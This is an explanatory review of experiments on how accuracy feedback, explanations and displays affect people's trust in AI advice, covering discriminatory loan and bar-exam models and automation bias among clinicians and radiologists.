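The table shows how each addition changed the weight people gave the AI's advice and the error in their final estimates. Each effect is the midpoint of the reported confidence interval, in standard deviations. Results from the first experiment come before those from the second. An asterisk marks effects that could be due to chance.

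| Addition | Weight of advice | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | +0.30, +0.27 | −0.16, −0.05* |
| Explanation of the AI in general | +0.15, +0.09* | −0.06*, 0.00* |
| Explanation of the single estimate | +0.13*, +0.14* | −0.05*, +0.01* |

Feedback raised reliance in both experiments, but the evidence that explanations did so was weaker. Ahn and colleagues conclude that explanations did not robustly improve trust. But all four estimates for explanations are positive, and they average nearly half the effect of feedback. Explanations may therefore have had a small effect that neither experiment was large enough to establish. Combining explanations with feedback made no detectable difference beyond their separate effects.

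Ahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that people judge each other by their intentions but machines by their outcomes. This could explain why feedback had more influence than explanations, although a reason for a prediction is not quite an intention.

The experiment compared explanations with information about accuracy, not with accuracy itself. Feedback probably raised reliance because the AI was better than most participants, so the feedback showed it performing well. Earlier speed-dating research by Yin and colleagues suggests that feedback would have lowered reliance if the AI had performed badly.

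Feedback improved people's estimates much less than it increased their reliance on the AI. One reason may be that it made them respond to the advice more erratically. Someone who starts at 50%, sees the AI's estimate of 70% and moves to 80% has a weight of advice of 1.5, which counts as more trust than adopting the AI's estimate exactly. People overshot the AI's estimate in this way 21.3% of the time with feedback, compared with 8.5% without it. They also moved away from the AI's estimate more often with feedback, 6.6% of the time compared with 3.2%.

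Some of the apparent rise in trust may therefore be a greater willingness to give extreme answers, since people who keep seeing yes-or-no outcomes may learn to answer closer to 0% or 100%. Moving moderately past the advice doesn't seem to have hurt them, as their estimates tended to improve more as the weight of advice rose towards 2. Above 2, the benefit shrank. People who moved away from the advice did worse.

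When people who got feedback had followed the AI and ended up further from the truth, they tended to give less weight to its estimate for the next couple and to make a larger error. This resembles the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found, but the result here comes from exploratory analyses.

### What the meta-analyses can compare

Meta-analyses of trust combine many studies, so they might help rank how much accuracy and explanations matter. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) used 10 studies that reported correlations and 11 that compared groups. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) extended this work to automation in general, using 16 studies that reported correlations and 30 that compared groups. The table adds the average correlation for explainability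 from Atf and Lewis's analysis of AI.

| Analysis | What might affect trust | Correlation with trust | Difference between groups (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots (2011) | Performance, such as reliability | 0.34 (5 studies) | 0.71 (2 studies) |
| Robots (2011) | Other attributes, such as personality | 0.03 (5 studies) | 0.47 (8 studies) |
| Automation (2016) | The automation | 0.41 | 0.53 |
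| Automation (2016) | The person using it | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| AI (2025) | Explainability | 0.20 (90 studies) | not included |

Taken at face value, the correlations suggest that performance explains about three times as much of the variation in trust as explainability does. But the figure for performance comes from five robot studies whose results varied far more than chance would explain. Hancock and colleagues point out that the larger effect of performance in the group comparisons rests on only two studies. The "other attributes" of robots include how close they are and how human they seem, so their low correlation with trust is weak evidence about explanations, and the 2016 categories are even broader.

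*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), one of two later analyses that deal specifically with AI, examined 65 articles and found that reliability was one of many predictors of trust. Some of the others, such as how human the AI seemed, had nothing to do with performance. This confirms that reliability matters but doesn't show that it is the most important factor.

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 effect sizes from 136 studies covering more than 119,000 people. They studied acceptance, meaning how favourably people view AI as a replacement for a human and how willing they are to use it. They highlighted the importance of the AI's capability, whether it advises or acts, whether it is a specialist or a generalist, and how human it seems. They also examined transparency and reliability but didn't highlight either.

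Accuracy may still matter, because Li and colleagues count it as part of capability. They use "reliability" to mean how far people can anticipate a system's performance. Acceptance differs from trust, since someone may trust an AI's forecasts but still want a person to make the decision.

### Why a ranking can change

Even a perfect experiment couldn't show whether accuracy or explanations matter more in general, because the result depends on how much the researchers vary each one. Suppose each ten percentage points of accuracy raise trust by 0.15 points, and a good explanation raises it by 0.2. If an experiment compares models that are 70% and 75% accurate, accuracy changes trust by only 0.075 points, so the explanation has the larger effect. If the models are 60% and 95% accurate, accuracy changes trust by 0.525 points and has the larger effect. Researchers have no natural way to decide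 how many points of accuracy to compare with one explanation.

Accuracy can also affect people's trust only if they know something about it. In the tweet experiment, participants could judge the classifier's verdicts against their own idea of what was offensive. In the second speed-dating experiment, participants without feedback never learned how well the AI was doing. Ahn and colleagues cite work by Lu and Yin, who found that people with little feedback tend to judge a model by how often it agrees with them. Someone whose own answers are usually wrong could then trust a more accurate model less.

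A loan officer can read a model's explanation long before she learns whether its prediction was right, so explanations could influence her trust more than accuracy does.

### Judging the model by its explanation

Someone who can't see how accurate a model is might judge its accuracy by the quality of its explanations. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an impression of one quality influences judgments of others. It can work in either direction, so a bad explanation can damage trust in an accurate model.

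The 76% accurate tweet classifier provides some evidence of this. Its verdicts were the same whether the highlights were truthful or random, but random highlights lowered its trust score from 2.6 to 2.2. People also said they understood it less and found it less predictable. Compared with truthful highlights, random ones did not similarly lower trust in the other two classifiers. Perhaps explanations influence people most when a model's record is mixed, since the 76% classifier made three or four mistakes in 15 tweets, but the experiment tested too few levels of accuracy (three) to establish this.

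It makes sense to judge a model by its explanation if the explanation shows how the model actually works. If a classifier labels a tweet offensive because of the word "Tuesday", for example, something is wrong with the classifier. The random highlights didn't show how the classifier worked, so they gave people no good reason to trust it less.

But users can judge fidelity only by whether the highlighted words look sensible, and truthful highlights probably looked more sensible than random ones. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of truthfulness and plausibility. To do that, researchers would need to test plausible but false explanations, which Papenmeier and colleagues leave to future research.

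Merely being given an explanation might also reassure people. Papenmeier and colleagues describe a 1978 study by Langer and others in which people were more likely to agree to a request if it came with a reason, even a meaningless one. The quality of the reason mattered more when agreeing had larger consequences.

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested explanations that could expose a model's mistakes. They asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job in insurance and finance. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an AI's suitability score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a chart of how five facts had affected the score. When the score was wrong, the chart also contained errors. In one case, it counted an above-average final grade heavily against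 the applicant, which participants could have noticed by checking the CV.

People who saw the charts felt they understood the system better than people who didn't, but they also stayed closer to the scores when the scores were wrong. The charts made no detectable difference when the scores were right. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people may take the presence of an explanation as evidence that a system is trustworthy.

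If that were the full explanation, the charts should also have raised people's ratings of the system's competence and their trust in it, but they had no detectable effect on either. The researchers also suggest that people may have followed the scores more closely because they felt they understood them. Accuracy did affect the trust ratings, which averaged 2.97 out of 5 for accurate scores and 2.53 for inaccurate ones.

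## Do accuracy figures and explanations expose a discriminatory model or make it look fair?

Charts that explain an AI's scores can lead people to follow those scores more closely, even when the scores are wrong. If the wrong scores fall mainly on one group, the charts may help hide discrimination. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested this with a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers in the US. The model predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass, and it is right 93.7% of the time.

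### How such a model can be 93.7% accurate

The figure is high because almost everyone passes the exam. The researchers used the records of about 20,000 people who took it between 1991 and 1997, and predicting that all of them passed would be right 94.8% of the time. Using race and gender therefore made the predictions slightly worse than using no information.

The two rules differ only in what they predict for Black men. Changing that prediction from "pass" to "fail" makes it right for each Black man who failed and wrong for each who passed. Accuracy falls by 1.1 percentage points, so for every 1,000 candidates, the Black men who passed must outnumber those who failed by 11. The 18 and the 7 in the table are invented, but any two numbers that differ by 11 would give the same accuracy.

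| Of 1,000 candidates | Passed | Failed | Model predicts | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 18 | 7 | all fail | 7 |
| Everyone else | 930 | 45 | all pass | 930 |
| Total | 948 | 52 | | 937 |

The model wrongly fails all 18 Black men who passed and wrongly fails nobody else. It is right about 28% of Black men and 95% of everyone else, so separate accuracy figures for each group would expose the problem. The overall figure doesn't expose it, because a small group has little effect on the total. If Black men make up 2.5% of candidates, being wrong about every one of them would lower a model's overall accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

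The 93.7% figure sounds good only to someone who doesn't know the pass rate. Similarly, if 95% of a bank's borrowers repay their loans, a loan officer has no reason to be impressed by a credit model that is 94% accurate.

### True facts that make the model look fair

In the experiment, 83 people judged whether each of eight candidates would pass. All of them saw the candidate's profile and the model's prediction, and read that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. One group saw only this. A second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. A third group saw those statistics, charts of the candidate's scores, and short profiles of three similar candidates.

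All of this information was true, but it did little to help people judge whether the model was fair. The charts covered facts that the model ignored, such as grades. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results but not the model's predictions, which might have revealed that it failed every Black man. Correll and colleagues call such material "trust junk", a term from earlier research.

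People who saw everything, including the accuracy statistics and charts, agreed with the model about 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups combined. They also agreed with more of its mistakes (89.3% compared with 75.3%). Their trust scores averaged 25.3, compared with 16.8 for people who saw the least. People who saw the accuracy statistics but not the charts averaged 20.1, which was not detectably different from either of the other groups.

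The evidence that the extra information made the model seem fairer is weaker. Participants rated the model's fairness across races from 1 to 7, and the average was 3.9 in the group that saw the least information and 4.8 in each of the others. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ detectably between groups. If the extra information had no effect and the four ratings were independent, at least one would still show a difference as strong as the one for race about 13% of the time.

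Participants' written comments are consistent with the race rating. In the group shown the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out how the model made its predictions, although the researchers describe it as "a glorified if statement".

The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had only 27 or 28 people. The fullest display added several things at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. People may have found the charts convincing, or they may have given up trying to understand so much detail. The researchers also deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have shown that the model used only race and gender.

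### Displays that show the bias

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, studied displays that do include this kind of information. Their 818 participants saw recommendations from a loan model trained on US census data. In a test, the model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Each participant saw seven scenarios, one of which compared a man and a woman whose listed details were otherwise identical but who got different recommendations.

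Of these participants, 438 used one of six existing kinds of display, including LIME and two versions of SHAP. The other 380 took part in three controlled experiments, each comparing two displays or two models. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| What changed | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs also stated the effect of each input | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
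| A fairer model replaced the biased one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| A more complicated display replaced a simpler one | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the first experiment, everyone saw graphs showing how the recommendation would change with each input, such as age or sex. People with the basic version had to work out from the graphs how much each input mattered, while those with the clearer version could see this by moving the mouse over the graph. People with the clearer version understood the model better, saw more bias in it and trusted it less.

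The second experiment used the same display, but one group saw a model that approved men and women at similar rates, and likewise older and younger people. People trusted this model more, as they should have if they cared about bias, even though it was slightly less accurate (79.0% versus 81.4%).

In the third experiment, both groups saw the same biased model, but one had extra graphs to explore and the other had a simpler display without axes. People with the extra graphs perceived less bias and trusted the model more, although they understood it about as well as the other group did. So a company could get people to trust a biased model more by changing how it presents the model.

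The smaller effects are less certain than the paper suggests. With about 75 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.32 standard deviations to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for effects as small as 0.20, probably because the analysis counted each person's answers to the seven scenarios separately. This overstates the evidence because one person's answers tend to be similar. The gains in comprehension from the clearer graphs and in trust from the fairer model are large enough to remain convincing despite this problem, but the effect of the more complicated display needs to be tested with more people.

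### Does seeing the bias explain the loss of trust?

Kaufman and colleagues argue that people trust a model less when they understand it better because understanding it helps them see its bias. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the relationship between two things passes through a third.

Among the people who used the six existing displays, each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias. Each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect of comprehension on trust:

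0.27 × −2.35 = −0.63

The direct effect, which doesn't pass through perceived bias, was +0.05 and could be due to chance. Adding the direct and indirect effects gives a total of −0.58 points of trust for each additional point of comprehension.

The averages for the displays roughly agree with this estimate. Four of the displays stated the effect of each input, and people who used them scored about 15.5 points higher on comprehension than people who had to infer the effects. That should lower their trust by about 9 points (15.5 × −0.58), and it was actually about 6 points lower.

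However, the calculation assumes that perceived bias lowers trust and can't prove it. People who already distrusted the model may have been quicker to call it biased, and a general suspicion of AI could have affected both answers. In addition, two of the four statements used to measure perceived bias were about whether the model used all the features it should and no unnecessary ones. Someone who thought a lender should check an applicant's credit history could therefore score higher on perceived bias without noticing anything about sex.

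The second and third experiments provide better evidence because the researchers changed the model or the display themselves. These experiments still can't fully isolate the effect of perceived bias, since extra graphs might raise trust by making the model look sophisticated. People also trusted the model more when they expected it to give them a loan, just as people in other experiments judged systems more favourably after a good result.

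### What a display has to show

The two studies seem to disagree about whether more information raises or lowers trust in a biased model, but they showed people different information. The bar exam displays never showed how race affected a prediction, and the charts encouraged people to assume that grades mattered. The clearest loan displays listed sex among the inputs and showed how much it had raised or lowered the recommendation. More information seems to expose discrimination when it shows that the model uses the protected trait, and otherwise to reassure people.

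This can't be the whole explanation, because both displays in the third loan experiment showed the effect of sex. The extra graphs may have drawn attention away from it, as the charts may have done in the bar exam experiment.

Showing a protected trait can also make people suspect a model that isn't using it unfairly. Some participants called even the fairer loan model discriminatory because sex and age were among its inputs. All 19 non-binary participants across the surveys called the model discriminatory, whichever version they saw. The researchers suggest they may have felt excluded because the model had only two categories for sex.

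Dodge, Liao and colleagues (*Explaining Models*, 2019) tested how directly an explanation has to mention race. They asked 160 online workers to rate the fairness of a model's predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. The model had learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida, either in their original form or processed to reduce racial bias. Each worker saw one of four kinds of explanation. One listed the weight of each input as a row of plus or minus signs. Another was a counterfactual, such as a statement that the model would not have expected a Black defendant to reoffend if he had been White.

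Each worker judged six defendants, including two borderline cases where changing only the defendant's race could reverse the prediction. Workers rated those two predictions as less fair than the other four, and the gap was larger when the explanations were counterfactuals than when they were lists of weights. People may therefore overlook race in a list of weights but react when they read that it decided a particular case.

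The reaction also depended on whether people thought using race was fair. About a third of the workers considered it fair or were neutral, and they did not rate the model trained on the original records as less fair. Showing that a model uses a protected trait is therefore unlikely to lower trust among people who don't object to its use.

The statistical evidence for this last point is fragile. The researchers expected counterfactuals to work best at exposing the bias in the original records. They found no sign of this (p = 0.66) until they added workers' views on race to the analysis (p = 0.03). They asked for those views after the workers had rated the predictions, so the explanations may have influenced the answers.

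### Discrimination through stand-in traits

When a model discriminates through a proxy such as postcode, an accurate list of its inputs will show only the postcode, and people may not realise what it stands for.

Designers can also deliberately use explanations to make a discriminatory model look fair. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, developed a method for producing misleading explanations and showed that these explanations could lead experts to trust a problematic model. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, note that such explanations can rely on innocent-looking inputs that correlate with sensitive ones.

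Schoeffer and colleagues tested whether people judge a model by the words it appears to use. They asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. An AI gave them recommendations that followed gender stereotypes. For example, it mistook three of the four female professors for teachers, but none of the three male professors.

One group saw only the recommendations. The other two saw the same recommendations with highlighted words, which came from a different model for each group. One model used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and indirect cues such as "dance" and "engineering". The researchers chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so both made the same mistakes.

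| | No highlights | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness rating (1–5) | not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Final answers right | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Gap between women and men professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | wider | 9.7 points |

People rated the model that used job-related words as much fairer, though its recommendations were no less biased. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary of the research, that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw gendered words than when they saw job-related ones. But they were no better at telling its right recommendations from its wrong ones.

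Highlighting gendered words still made people's errors more equal between women and men. Without highlights, people mistook 41.3% of women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of men professors. Highlighting gendered words halved this gap because it led people to resist the stereotype, classifying more women as professors and more men as teachers, whether or not this was correct. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap. An explanation can therefore make decisions fairer by one measure without helping people rely on the AI appropriately.

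People who thought the AI was less fair overrode it more often. Those who gave it the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who gave it the highest overrode 31%. They rated fairness after finishing the task, so some may have rated the AI unfair because they had often disagreed with it.

### Noticing the bias and still following it

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) compared a protected trait with a stand-in more directly. The study asked 350 people to predict whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The loan records were real, but the researchers had added a gender or a college to each one. Some participants saw predictions from a model that used the applicant's gender, and others saw predictions from one that used the applicant's college. Some of the colleges were for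 women only. In both cases, the model approved 60% of the men and 40% of the women that each participant saw.

Some participants also saw a chart of how each input had affected the prediction. The table compares them with people who saw no chart.

| What the model used | Effect of the chart on fairness ratings | Effect on the share of women people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | −0.89 points | −13 percentage points |
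| College | +0.11 points, possibly chance | −7 percentage points |

The fairness ratings fit the idea that a display must show the protected trait to expose discrimination. People rated the model as less fair when the chart showed it using gender, but not when the chart showed it using women's colleges. People who trusted AI more in general were also more likely to consider the model that used women's colleges fair, but general trust had no detectable effect on ratings of the model that used gender.

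However, the charts led people to approve fewer women in both cases, even when they recognised the bias. Some participants took the chart as information about the colleges. One saw that a women's college had counted against an applicant and wrote that the applicant "didn't go to a good college". The charts also made people's predictions slightly more accurate, but only because the researchers had designed the data so that women were more likely to repay late.

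This result is hard to reconcile with the biography experiment, where people who saw gendered words overrode the AI more often. The results may differ because people can see that a word like "husband" doesn't make someone a teacher, and they can judge the rest of the biography for themselves. In the loan task, they had little idea who would repay, and gender was only one bar in a chart that seemed to add up the case for and against each applicant. One participant approved of a refusal because the applicant seemed to have "more negatives than positives", although this was true only if gender counted.

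After participants had judged ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told them all that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, and that this falls short of the 80% rule, a US guideline for detecting discrimination. Some participants in the college groups also saw which colleges had mostly female students. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

Among people who had charts, learning about the bias raised the share of women they approved by 8 percentage points when the model used gender and 7 when it used colleges. When the model used colleges, learning about the colleges as well brought the increase to 10 points. Without charts, learning about both the bias and the colleges made people rate the model as less fair but did not detectably change their decisions. Perhaps they knew that the model was biased but couldn't tell which refusals the bias had caused.

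The disclosures mostly undid the harm from the charts. The experiment did not detect fairer decisions among people who had both disclosures and charts than among people who had neither. Some weren't bothered by the bias, and one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Everyone learned about the bias at the same point, so the increases could also partly reflect practice.

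### When accuracy and bias both vary

Most of these experiments used a single level of accuracy, so they can't show how much people care about bias compared with accuracy. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) varied both in a computer game about drilling for oil. With advice from an AI, 435 participants chose where to drill on a map. They earned points for finding oil but lost points for drilling in forest. The advice came in three levels of accuracy. A biased version ignored the penalty for drilling in forest, and the researchers told its users so.

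People's behaviour followed the AI's accuracy more closely than their stated opinions did. They clicked closer to the spot the AI recommended when it was more accurate. With the least accurate version, they clicked about as far from that spot as two random points on the map are from each other, so they were largely ignoring the advice. But in a questionnaire afterwards, median acceptance of the AI differed by less than 5 points out of 40 between the most and least accurate versions.

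Bias had much less effect on how well people played. When forest was cheap to drill, people scored about 74 points per turn with the biased version and 75 with the unbiased one. When forest was expensive to drill, they scored 71 with the biased version and 74 with the unbiased one, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers did not report how closely people followed the biased advice, so the scores are only indirect evidence of reliance.

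This doesn't show that people would be equally untroubled by demographic bias. The biased advice lost the players a few points but didn't treat one group of people worse than another. Players could also correct for it easily, because they could see the forest on the map and drill somewhere else. A loan officer can't correct a model's bias against women in this way unless she can see how much an applicant's sex, or a stand-in for it, lowered the score.

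## Do trained professionals respond differently from laypeople?

Most people in these experiments were paid online workers who had never assessed loans or screened job applicants for a living. Professionals know the task better, so they may recognise wrong advice more easily, but they may also be quicker to dismiss a machine. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have tested hundreds of doctors on real cases for which other doctors had already established the correct diagnosis.

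### A biased model in the hospital

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians can spot a biased model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the US. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem, and saw their chest X-rays. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause.

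According to Miliard's news report on the trial, *JAMA research*, clinicians first worked on their own to diagnose two patients and then diagnosed six with an AI's predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a biased model made them for the other three. Nobody told the clinicians which was which. Half of them also saw heatmaps, which colour the areas of the X-ray that most affected a prediction. The results in the table come from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

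| What clinicians saw | Change from their accuracy without AI (about 73%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | still a serious drop, which the heatmaps did not repair |

The extra 1.5 points with heatmaps, when clinicians used the standard model, could easily be due to chance. Each half of the sample had only about 230 clinicians, and each clinician made nine judgments with that model.

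Each clinician saw one of three biases, which appear in the trial's registration, reproduced in Syfrah's *NCT06098950*:

- The model always predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.
- It always predicted heart failure for patients with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- It always predicted COPD when the researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray.

Only the age bias is clearly demographic. Body weight is borderline, because people face discrimination for it but it is also medically relevant to heart failure. The filter has nothing to do with the patient. The 11.3-point drop is averaged across all three biases, so it shows that clinicians follow a systematically wrong model, but not how readily they would follow one biased against a group of patients.

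The heatmaps contained a clue to the age bias because they highlighted bones, whose density reveals a patient's age, although pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. A patch of colour over the collarbone doesn't explicitly show that the model is using age. Laypeople who judged biased loan models also tended to miss the bias unless the display named the trait behind it.

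A later experiment measured the harm from wrong predictions more directly. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with the same condition. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw AI predictions that were nearly all wrong.

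For another group, the wrong prediction was replaced by a message that the model was deferring to them. This restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left more conditions untreated than they did without AI. They may have taken the deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it wasn't.

### Wrong advice at different levels of experience

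*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether doctors treat advice differently when they think it comes from a machine. The participants were 138 radiologists, who specialise in reading scans, and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in it. Each diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays and written advice, which was wrong for two of the patients. Human experts prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

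Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, while the other physicians showed no detectable preference. The label made no detectable difference to the accuracy of either group's diagnoses, so the radiologists' algorithm aversion appeared in their ratings of the advice but not in their use of it.

| On the two cases with wrong advice | Radiologists | Other physicians |
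|---|---|---|
| Got both wrong | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Got both right | 28.3% | 17.3% |

These figures imply that radiologists were correct about 50% of the time when the advice was wrong, compared with 38% for the other physicians. Radiologists also lowered their ratings more sharply when the advice was wrong. But they may have been better at reading X-rays. The experiment can't show how much the wrong advice lowered either group's accuracy, because everyone received advice.

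Two cases per person are too few to establish Gaube and colleagues' conclusion that individual doctors vary widely in how susceptible they are to wrong advice. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of getting each case right, a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter would get both right, which is close to what happened.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category from a fake AI system, whose suggestions the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

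| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher. They resisted the AI's wrong suggestions better than the others but still gave the wrong category more than half the time. The group had only five people, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

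The radiologists never read mammograms without suggestions, so the gap between the last two columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. The experiment also exaggerates how much harm overreliance would do in a clinic, because the fake system was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. In the main part of the experiment, 30% of suggestions were wrong, and the inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy works out at about 62%. If only 5% were wrong and the radiologists behaved the same way, it would be about 77%.

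A study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham avoids two of these problems. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes how ten mammogram readers judged cases without AI, then judged cases with a commercial system six weeks later. The final test set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 false alarms. On the missed cancers, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On the false alarms, however, readers recognised that the woman was healthy more often with AI (39% of the time) than without it (21%).

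This difference makes sense if professionals, like laypeople, reject wrong advice mainly when they can check it. Readers can examine a spot that the AI has marked, but they have no mark to examine when it misses a cancer. Alternatively, readers may have become less inclined to suspect cancer in the second round, which would lower both false alarms and detections. The eye-tracking data slightly favour the explanation that readers relied on the AI, since they looked at the missed cancers a little less intently than before.

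### Do explanations change clinicians' trust?

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviewed ten studies of practising clinicians. Five found that explanations increased trust and three found no significant effect. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation, and complicated or contradictory ones could reduce trust. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

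Counting studies this way gives weak evidence as much weight as stronger evidence. One of the five positive studies didn't clearly report how many clinicians took part, and one of the three that found no effect had only two physicians. Much of the positive evidence is clinicians' own opinions. In a study of pathologists, for example, about 70% agreed that explanations had increased their trust. In the largest study, of 295 Taiwanese physicians, those who found an AI's results easier to understand were more inclined to trust it, but this doesn't show that explanations caused the trust.

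In one study, 41 medical practitioners accepted an AI's chemotherapy recommendations more readily when it explained them, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. Clinicians also skipped explanations that were long or repetitive.

Specialists may benefit less than other doctors when an AI marks its findings on an image. Rosenbacke describes a 2023 experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave 223 physicians advice about X-rays, with or without marks on the image. The marks improved the accuracy of internal and emergency physicians (p = 0.042) but had no detectable effect on that of radiologists (p = 0.12). These two results are too close to show that the groups differ. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reports a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone,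 87.7% with an AI and 88.5% with an AI and heatmap-style explanations, but the last increase could be due to chance.

### Physicians and language models

Checking a chatbot's diagnosis may take a doctor as much work as making one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested whether training protects doctors from a chatbot's mistakes. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

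Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Because only half the recommendations contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group without AI, so some of the 28 points may reflect the absence of correct advice rather than harm from the errors.

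A follow-up trial from 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 to 72 physicians with AI training. The recommendations again contained errors in three of six cases. Some physicians also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgment of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The trial tested the two additions together, so it can't show which helped.

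Physicians can also make too little use of a good chatbot. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians scored 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. A trial of 58 physicians in Pakistan found a much larger difference. Physicians scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources, according to LUMS, the Pakistani university whose researchers ran the trial. Physicians without AI scored much lower in this trial than in the first, so those in Pakistan may have had more to gain, but the trials differed in too many ways to be sure.

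The form of the advice matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from scans and short descriptions. Some worked without AI, and the rest got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The last column gives a range where the rate depended on whether the accompanying explanation was right.

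| Format | Accuracy compared with no AI | GPT-4's own accuracy | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points, possibly chance | 75% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | +2.5 points, possibly chance | 65% (first choice) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists catch the model's errors, but this holds only in comparison with a ranked list of diagnoses. The list may have made radiologists feel they had considered every possibility. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only one diagnosis. They did better mainly because they accepted right diagnoses slightly more often and GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. High school graduates who judged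 a chatbot's science answers showed the same pattern.

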